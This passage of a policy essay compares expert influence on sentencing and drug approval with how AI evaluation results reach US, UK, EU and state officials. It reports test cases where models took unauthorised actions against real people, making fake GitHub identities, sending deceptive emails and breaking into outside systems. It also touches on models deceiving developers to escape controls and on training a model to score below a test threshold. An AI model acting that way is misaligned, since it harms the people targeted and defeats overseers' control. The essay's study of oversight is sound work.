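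Then Robert Jenrick, the Conservative justice spokesman, attacked the guideline in Parliament and accused Shabana Mahmood, the Labour Lord Chancellor, of enshrining a "two-tier approach to sentencing". She asked the council to delete the whole list. In her letter, *The Imposition of Community and Custodial Sentences Guideline*, Mahmood (2025) accepted that the disparity was real. She argued that the response was a policy matter for people who answer to voters, and that the list treated offenders differently because of their race.

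The council held a special meeting to consider her request. Davis (2025) told her in *The Imposition of community and custodial sentences guideline* that the council had found no mistake in how it prepared the guideline and no new evidence that undermined it, and that it would not remove the list. Parliament then passed an Act to block the list, which became law on 19 June, according to the Ministry of Justice's *New law to ensure fairness for all in court*.

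This wasn't simply a victory of politics over evidence. The council had good evidence of a disparity, but Davis's letters cite no study showing that more reports would reduce it. Mahmood objected on principle, so more research on the disparity wouldn't have answered her. Jenrick's argument was weaker. He said the guideline would make prison less likely for minorities, but as Davis pointed out, a report only provides information, and it often counts against the offender.

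The *Sentencing Act 2026* then gave the Lord Chancellor and the Lord Chief Justice the vetoes described earlier. The Lord Chancellor must also approve the council's annual business plan, which lists the guidelines it intends to prepare, or give Parliament reasons for refusing. A minister who can keep a subject out of the plan may never need to veto a guideline on it. The Ministry of Justice said the vetoes would end a "democratic deficit". Julian Roberts, a former council member, disagrees, and in *The politicisation of sentencing guidance in England & Wales* (2026) he considers control of the business plan as troubling as the veto.

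### Which duties go with influence?

The US Sentencing Commission published four reports on cocaine before Congress changed the law. Publishing them had little effect by itself, but the reports were useful once Congress was ready to act.

Consultation was no more reliable. The drug advisers gave their advice and ministers overruled it. The Sentencing Council's consultation drew a favourable response from a minister whose government was then replaced. Rock would expect this, since the approvers he describes can change while the evidence stays the same.

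A duty to give reasons seems to work better when someone can overturn a poorly reasoned decision. A Minnesota judge who departs from the sentencing guidelines has to consider that an appeal court could overturn the sentence. A Lord Chancellor who vetoes a guideline has to explain the decision to Parliament, where the government usually has a majority, and the explanation need only address public confidence, not whether the guideline would work.

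None of these criminal justice bodies had a strong duty to base their decisions on the evidence. Minnesota's commission came closest, because it treated its projections of the prison population as a constraint. Its guidelines would also take effect if the legislature did nothing, an advantage that the four kinds of duty don't capture. The table compares the bodies on this point.

| Body | What happens if politicians do nothing |
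|---|---|
| Minnesota commission | Its guidelines take effect |
| US Sentencing Commission, on its own guidelines | Its amendments take effect |
| US Sentencing Commission, on minimum sentences set by statute | The old minimums remain |
| UK drugs council | The drug's legal status stays the same |
| Washington State institute | Existing programmes and laws continue |
| Sentencing Council, before March 2026 | Its guidelines take effect |
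| Sentencing Council, since March 2026 | Its guidelines can't take effect |

Advice that takes effect automatically has a large advantage because politicians are busy and often divided. It can survive opposition that isn't strong enough to pass a new law. But legislators probably give experts this power mainly on subjects they are content to leave to experts, so some of the apparent influence may come from the choice of subject. Legislators can also take the power back, as happened to the Sentencing Council. The Washington institute shows that a body can be influential with hardly any legal power if the people with power want its answers.

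### How drug approval differs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has the duty that these bodies lacked. Since 1962, companies have had to provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that a new drug works. The FDA must refuse approval if the evidence falls short. A company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, so a company with weak evidence gains nothing from delay.

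The company pays for the trials and has an interest in good results, so the FDA doesn't rely on the company's summary. The agency can comment on the design before a trial starts, its statisticians can reanalyse the data, and its inspectors can visit the trial sites.

Even so, applying the standard takes judgement. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after almost all its outside advisers had found the evidence of benefit inadequate. It used a faster procedure that allows approval based on a change in a biological marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Three advisers resigned, and the manufacturer gave up the drug in 2024.

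Congress created the 1962 standard after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects, mostly in other countries. This looks like one of Tonry's windows of opportunity. But once the law was in place, the FDA could refuse a drug without a new scandal.

The same rule would be difficult to apply to sentencing. Companies, doctors and patients all agree that a medicine should improve health, so a trial can test whether it does. A legislature could require proof that a long sentence reduces crime before allowing judges to impose it, but people who support the sentence because the offender deserves it would reject that test.

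## How do evaluation results about AI models reach officials?

As of December 2026, a developer can release a frontier model in the United States, Britain or the European Union without any official's approval, whereas a new drug needs the FDA's approval before it can be sold in the United States. Officials learn about evaluation results through several voluntary and compulsory channels that arose separately, and most of the documents they receive come from the developers.

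### What developers publish

When a leading developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card with the findings of its own evaluators and sometimes of outsiders. Some cards are more than 200 pages long. In the earlier example of the practice network, the developer would report in the system card that the model fetched the hidden file in six of ten attempts, and would explain in its risk report why it still thought the model was safe to release.

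A minister's adviser, like anyone else, can download a system card on the day a model is released, but by then it is too late to ask for a harder test first. The developer also chooses what to test and how to describe the results.

California has made some reporting of evaluation results compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. By the time one of these large developers releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card.

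The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain why and keep the full version for five years. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a developer honestly reports a dangerous result, follows its own published safety plan and still releases the model, the Act gives the state no power to stop the release.

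### Testing by AISI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe. No British law requires developers to let AISI test unreleased models, so it has to persuade them.

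The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from leading developers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it said it had tested more than 30 models in two years. Its staff test whether models can help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, and how easily someone can defeat the models' safeguards. They give their findings to the developer, who may fix a weakness before release and mention the test in the system card. They can also brief ministers.

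AISI publishes some of its findings, including embarrassing ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that in July 2026 two of the models AISI was testing took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important cyber-safety filters. AISI made all this public, though no British AI law required it to.

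### Testing by CAISI, later CAISSI

The American testing body, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also began as an AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has ordered federal agencies to use it.

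The centre's testing began with voluntary agreements under which NIST would receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the agreements didn't provide for publishing the results and didn't include every frontier developer. The centre can share its findings with the developer and with other parts of government, but it can't order a developer to change or withhold a model.

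The US centre is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). It has no permanent director, so the head of NIST is filling in. The centre used to publish some of its evaluations, including a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but has stopped publishing its research. Its staff now also report informally to the White House.

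### The unpublished American framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which created a separate arrangement for testing models. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for developers and a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability. A model that scored above a threshold on these tests would count as a "covered frontier model".

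Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building passes the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which will get the model early to strengthen their defences. The 30 days come before those partners get the model, though press reports usually describe them as coming before the public release, which could be considerably later.

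The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides whether a model passes the threshold, but must first consult several other officials. The order doesn't list the Commerce Department among them, although the department is consulted, through NIST, on setting up the tests and the framework. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) nevertheless describes CAISSI as playing a role in the framework.

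The NSA has experts in hacking, although the size of its workforce is classified. But the order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, so an evaluation showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or that it deceives its developer, wouldn't by itself qualify the model as a covered frontier model.

The framework may be broader than that. The White House showed it to selected companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that there were no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026), so the public has to rely on people who have seen it or heard about it. Nolan reports that, by their accounts, it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Under the framework, developers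 should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies conduct the review, during which the developer's own staff have limited access to the model.

The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This excludes the leading Chinese models, which greatly worry officials in Washington. But a 30-day review would have little effect on a model that its Chinese developer never intended to submit.

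The order explicitly creates no licensing or approval requirement. The Congressional Research Service points out that developers could so decline to take part, and that even if they do take part, the review might be too short to find some risks. But the government has other powers. Days after the order, it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That may be an exaggeration, but a developer who has seen what happened to Anthropic has a strong reason to cooperate.

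The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It doesn't require them to warn the public, publish a summary or respond to a developer by the end of the 30 days.

### Reports to the EU AI Office

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission a stronger position. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached, which may be long before release. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

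The Commission published a more detailed code of practice in July 2025. A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to send the AI Office a model report containing its evaluation results and reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although the developer can sometimes take another 15 working days if it sends an interim version first. Deadlines for a first report of a serious incident range from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

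Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show in some other way that it meets its legal duties under the Act.

The AI Office keeps the full reports confidential. Under the code, developers publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may see much less than officials do.

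The duties to notify and evaluate have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test a model itself or hire independent experts to test it, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including technologists, lawyers and economists. Many of them work on other subjects, such as supporting European AI companies. The Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of outside help in evaluating risks that include cyberattacks and biological weapons.

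Unlike AISI and CAISI, the AI Office can both test models and regulate them. But a developer can submit its model report on the day of release and doesn't have to wait for a reply. An official who finds something alarming in the report will usually have to decide whether to act against a product people are already using.

### Reports to California and New York

SB 53 requires some confidential reports in addition to public disclosures. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, normally every three months. This is unusual because most rules apply only once a company releases a model, and a developer may use a model for months before then to write software or do research.

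Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office must review these reports and, from 2027, produce an annual summary with the names removed. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office has mainly dealt with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, and SB 53 doesn't require it to hire anyone who could repeat a developer's evaluation.

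New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). These reports are also exempt from the public records law. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones; a third state law, in Illinois, also starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)).

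New York is still recruiting the people who will read the reports. Its new AI oversight office, in the Department of Financial Services, made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

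Both states define an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. California's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Nobody reported any injuries, so those break-ins probably wouldn't count as losses of control under either law. State officials could therefore learn about some of the most worrying results from the news.

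### Outside evaluators and auditors

Developers also let private organisations test their models. METR, one of the best known, is an American non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' safety claims. Irregular, a security company, has run hacking tests for Meta.

The developer usually receives the results first. METR publishes many of its findings, and a developer may quote them in its system card, but no law requires an outside evaluator to send them to a government. Officials who want to use the results have to find and judge them. Officials may also see less than the evaluator did. METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, for example, drew partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

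A recent American agreement relies heavily on outside auditors but sends their reports to companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks it calls for. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, and an independent auditor assesses whether the controls work. All three report to the fourth layer, an independent committee of the company's board, which makes sure problems get fixed.

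A company's board can delay a launch faster than most governments can. But its directors also have to consider profits, and officials might never hear about an audit that went badly. Trump told reporters that the voluntary safety accord he signed with AI CEOs was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. He was also considering a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

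### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Officials can sometimes force a developer to hand over results it never meant to share. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

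Officials can subpoena internal tests that a developer left out of its system card. The FTC can sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices, or negotiate a settlement that binds the company for years. If a developer told customers that its safeguards were reliable after its own evaluators had repeatedly defeated them, the FTC could call that deception without deciding how dangerous the model was.

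The FTC has no special duty to assess catastrophic risks, and in this investigation it is asking about incidents that have already happened. It generally keeps subpoenaed documents confidential unless it uses them in a case, and it can close an investigation without taking action.

A lawsuit can also bring out documents, because each side can usually demand relevant records from the other. Groups can also sue the government for its records. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for records about the federal testing framework and received 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

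### What the recipients have to do

Nearly all the compulsory duties fall on developers. The table shows how little the recipients have to do once a result arrives.

| Result | Main recipient | When it arrives | Public? | Recipient's duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card or risk report | Anyone who reads it | System card usually at release | Yes, with some details removed | None |
| AISI test | AISI, the developer and ministers | Often before release | Sometimes | None |
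| CAISSI test | CAISSI, the developer and other officials | Often before release | Not at present | None |
| Review under Order 14409 | NSA and other federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No | NSA director decides whether the model is "covered" |
| EU model report | AI Office, a regulator | By release, or up to 15 working days later | Sometimes, as a summary | Keep it confidential |
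| California internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months | No | None beyond receiving it |
| California incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No | Review it and produce an annual summary |
| New York incident report, from 2027 | Department of Financial Services, a regulator | Within 72 hours | No | Annual reports, according to the governor's office |
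| Outside evaluator's report | The developer, then often the public | Varies | Often | None |
| Documents demanded by the FTC | FTC, a regulator | Usually after an incident or complaint | Not unless a case reveals them | Keep them confidential |

In all these cases, the model stays on sale or goes on sale if officials do nothing. Inaction by legislators helped Minnesota's sentencing commission, because its guidelines took effect unless legislators stopped them. An AI evaluator with an alarming result has to get someone to intervene, often within days and against the wishes of a large company.

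The Associated Press compares AI testing with American car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards, so one organisation has the test results, the expertise and the legal power. The EU AI Office comes closest to this for AI, although it depends mainly on developers' own tests. The United States separates testing, which CAISI does, from regulation, which falls to the FTC. The NSA also runs tests and decides which models count as covered, but it can't order a developer to hold one back.

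There can be good reasons to keep evaluation results secret. A detailed report of how a model broke into a network might help criminals do the same, and a company may be more candid if its rivals won't see what it submits. But if the results stay inside government, outsiders can't tell whether officials ignored them. A short public notice that officials had reviewed a model, found a serious problem and asked for a particular repair would give away very little.

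### Proposals for new duties

Some proposals would mainly improve how officials handle the information they already receive. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help a small state office that can't afford its own experts, but it wouldn't require anyone to act on the reports.

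The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that under Order 14409, the NSA's director both helps set the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for becoming a trusted partner.

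A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require pre-deployment evaluation of certain models, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would place federal oversight under civilian control. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Fortune that oversight belongs where people can see and question it, not inside the national security agencies.

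*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out a more demanding plan. It calls for a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. Under this plan, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

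David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules for its own benefit. Amodei's company, Anthropic, could afford requirements that might ruin a small competitor. But a fixed waiting period would slow Anthropic down too, and it would give evaluators time to work even if officials were slow or divided. The power to block training is less certain to help, because officials would still have to decide to use it. They might hesitate for the same reasons they do now, unless the law specified which results should stop training and required them to justify letting it continue.

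On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

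A promise to disclose incidents would be fairly easy to check if the compact defined an incident and set a deadline, but "independent checks" could range from a government inspection to a review by an auditor who reports only to the company's board. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so AISI may have to keep relying on developers' consent while negotiations continue.

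## Who can block, delay or speed up those results?

Several gatekeepers can block or delay AI safety results, though it is hard to find a law that gives them this power. In 2026 American officials stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations, kept their new testing framework private, and asked two developers to make British testers wait. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom said the trouble was about contact with an outside evaluator.

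Some gatekeepers control evidence by deciding who may test a model, who sees the result and whether the public hears about it. Others are approvers, whose consent a policy needs. Rock's argument is about approvers. An official suppressing a report doesn't confirm that argument, because the official may have no say over policy and those who do may never have heard of the report.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

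Administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put Order 14409 into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House, while CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. Gizmodo was summarising a Wall Street Journal story by Amrith Ramkumar, who relied on unnamed sources and broke the news on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order.

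The instruction came as concern grew that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to leave out some details, but a weaker reason to publish nothing.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made roughly this case to the White House. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement and accepted that advanced models raised security problems. But he pointed out that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese and American models and found serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's, which helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

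The Journal's sources described a pause, but nobody seems to have set an end date for it. The White House said it had finished the testing framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. In November CAISSI, as it was by then called, still wasn't publishing its research.

Rivalry between officials may also have played a part. According to the Journal's sources, some officials believed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and for the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. In Tonry's terms, this rivalry would be a bureaucratic filter. The security explanation could also be true, because an official can sincerely worry about biological weapons and also want a rival department to do less.

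The halt kept CAISI's findings from businesses, outside researchers and most legislators, though officials could still learn them. This could matter more later than it does now, because if an AI model causes a disaster, critics won't be able to cite evaluations they have never seen. When young people died in American boot camps, anyone who wanted to close the camps could cite 20 years of published studies.

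### Moving CAISSI closer to the White House

CAISI had unstable leadership even before the halt. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still joining (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director (SC Media, *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*).

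On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. A senior Commerce official said that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had himself invited Cairncross and Kratsios about six months earlier to help manage the centre.

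In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article, carried by ABC News, says critics fear the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

A tester who reports directly to the president's advisers can get an alarming result to them faster, but the advisers can also bury it more easily. None of the critics gave an example of an altered finding, so this is so far a risk rather than a known abuse. But if CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders can't compare its original findings with whatever the White House eventually announces.

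CAISI also has little legal protection from such changes. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that Congress hasn't written the centre's responsibilities into law. British ministers had to get an Act through Parliament and defend it in public to take control of sentencing guidelines, but the White House could change how CAISI's staff report without asking Congress.

### The framework only companies could read

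The White House completed its voluntary testing framework by the August deadline but wouldn't publish it. Order 14409 classifies the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for a covered model, but not the framework, which was meant to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

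The government also argued that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. This argument is reasonable for the tests, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to score below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry American officials most. The argument is harder to apply to rules on intellectual property, especially as the White House had already discussed the framework with private companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia's staff took part in the meetings.

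More than two dozen organisations on the left and right signed a letter asking the White House to release the framework, according to Semafor. The signatories, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and one other group, argued that Congress needed the framework to write its own rules for frontier models. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that final agency decisions like this are "textbook public records", and he filed his own request for a copy.

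Secrecy could also defeat the government's purpose. Developers can choose whether to submit a model, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that those that hadn't seen the framework might not take part because they knew too little about it. Officials nevertheless told companies they would hold a public event to promote it later in August.

In August, Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. Cairncross's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The group sued on 1 September, arguing that delay would make the records useless to people with decisions to make, including California legislators who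 were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

The government responded within two weeks, which surprised Marcus, who has campaigned for the framework's release. The 132 pages showed that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions, but officials had blacked out nearly everything else. The group's lawyer expected to agree a timetable for further releases soon. The lawsuit made officials respond, but they could still choose what to disclose, at least until a judge reviews the deletions.

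The framework also gives some support to Rock's claim that governments consult the organisations whose cooperation they need and can proceed without the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, while smaller developers didn't know what was in the final version. A voluntary framework for frontier models would be nearly worthless if the three leading American developers refused to join, but it could still work without a small company, even one it might put at a disadvantage.

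An earlier draft of Order 14409 reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, while the signed version gave it 30. Rock would expect a policy to shrink like this while officials sought agreement for it. But nobody has publicly established who asked for the change, and officials may have had their own doubts about a three-month wait.

### Making AISI wait

In September the White House extended its control to tests in another country. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the 22nd, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American agencies had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior American official told Politico, "they're American companies," and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

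If a new American model can break into government networks, American officials will understandably want to know before an ally does. But asking AISI to wait until after the release takes away its best opportunity to get a weakness fixed. The British testers can still use a public model, but ordinary customers usually can't turn off the safeguards the way AISI did in its July tests. The policy also delays a testing body with far more money than CAISI.

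Kelly writes that the companies declined to submit their models and that Anthropic had already declined once that month. Neither company replied to his questions before publication. If Politico's sources are right, the White House and the developers were both gatekeepers. AISI had no legal right to the models, so the White House only had to persuade the companies to withhold them.

They had reasons to agree. In June the Commerce Department had given Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that month OpenAI limited some new models to partners the government had vetted, at the government's request and without a public order. After that, a developer might treat even a polite government request almost as an instruction.

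Rock describes national governments negotiating with their own judges, departments and police, so his account doesn't prepare us for delays that start in another country. A British minister could want AISI's results, win the support of everyone in Britain whose approval was needed, and still not get them because an office in Washington had asked a Californian company to wait.

### Developers decide who gets access

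Outside testers need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and the developer can limit how long they have, which version they use and what they may publish. Government testers usually have to negotiate too. In May, CAISI gained access to models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI through new agreements with the companies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

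Developers can also get officials' attention sooner. In April Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. This alarmed officials in Washington and helped persuade the White House to back some safety measures, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). If Anthropic had kept quiet, officials might have learned about the model's abilities much later.

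Criminologists have a similar problem with the police, who hold the records of calls, arrests and complaints. A chief who expects an embarrassing study may refuse to share them. Even in Minneapolis, where the department was willing, officers often ignored the coloured forms. Departments that volunteer for research may also be better run than those that don't. Developers that welcome outside testers may likewise be more careful than those that turn them away, so good results from willing developers are weak evidence about the others.

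But a criminologist who is refused has more alternatives. If one American police agency won't repeat an experiment, another may. Researchers can interview victims without going through the police, as national crime surveys do, and they can watch officers on the street. Police departments are also public bodies, so researchers can request records under freedom of information laws and challenge a refusal.

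Only a few companies develop frontier models, and tests of one company's model are a poor substitute for tests of another's. As private companies, they don't have to answer freedom of information requests. Their control over testing is strongest before release, when a finding could most easily lead to changes, and over models they use only inside the company. After release, outsiders can pay to use a model and run many tests themselves. If the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, it loses most of its control, because anyone with enough computing power can examine a copy.

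### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on a developer's staff, who can explain how the company trained a model or point out a problem the tests missed. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

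OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, although talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

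These accounts are partly compatible, because someone whose job is to brief an evaluator could still share something that the company's rules protect. OpenAI could be enforcing those rules fairly, or using them to get rid of people it found inconvenient. Outsiders can't judge which without seeing the rules and the messages to METR. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, so contact with a safety evaluator doesn't excuse every disclosure.

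Even if OpenAI is entirely right, the dismissals may lead employees who aren't sure what the rules allow to tell METR less, or to ask a manager first and wait for an answer. David Nutt's dismissal gave British drug advisers a similar reason for caution, but his ranking of drugs was already public. An employee at a developer may know about a problem that nobody outside could discover. OpenAI could limit the damage by publishing clear rules on what its staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission.

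OpenAI has argued for more public oversight than the United States has now. It called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the Journal reported the halt in June, and its *A blueprint for a federal framework* supports transparency and independent oversight. The company may well be sincere, but an employee who talks too freely to an evaluator is much harder for it to manage than a government tester working under an agreement it has negotiated.

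### Which people correspond to Rock's approvers?

The closest counterparts in American AI policy to the people Rock named don't all have the same power.

| Rock's approver | Closest counterpart in AI | Does policy need their consent? | Can they control evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of departments | The Commerce and Treasury secretaries, the National Cyber Director and others | Often | Yes, including what CAISSI publishes |
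| Chiefs of police | Chief executives of the leading developers | Yes, if the policy is voluntary | Yes, especially before release |
| Judges | Federal judges | No, but they can overturn it afterwards | Sometimes, by ordering officials to release records |
| Politicians from both parties | Members of Congress | For new laws, but not for most executive action | They can demand it, with mixed success |

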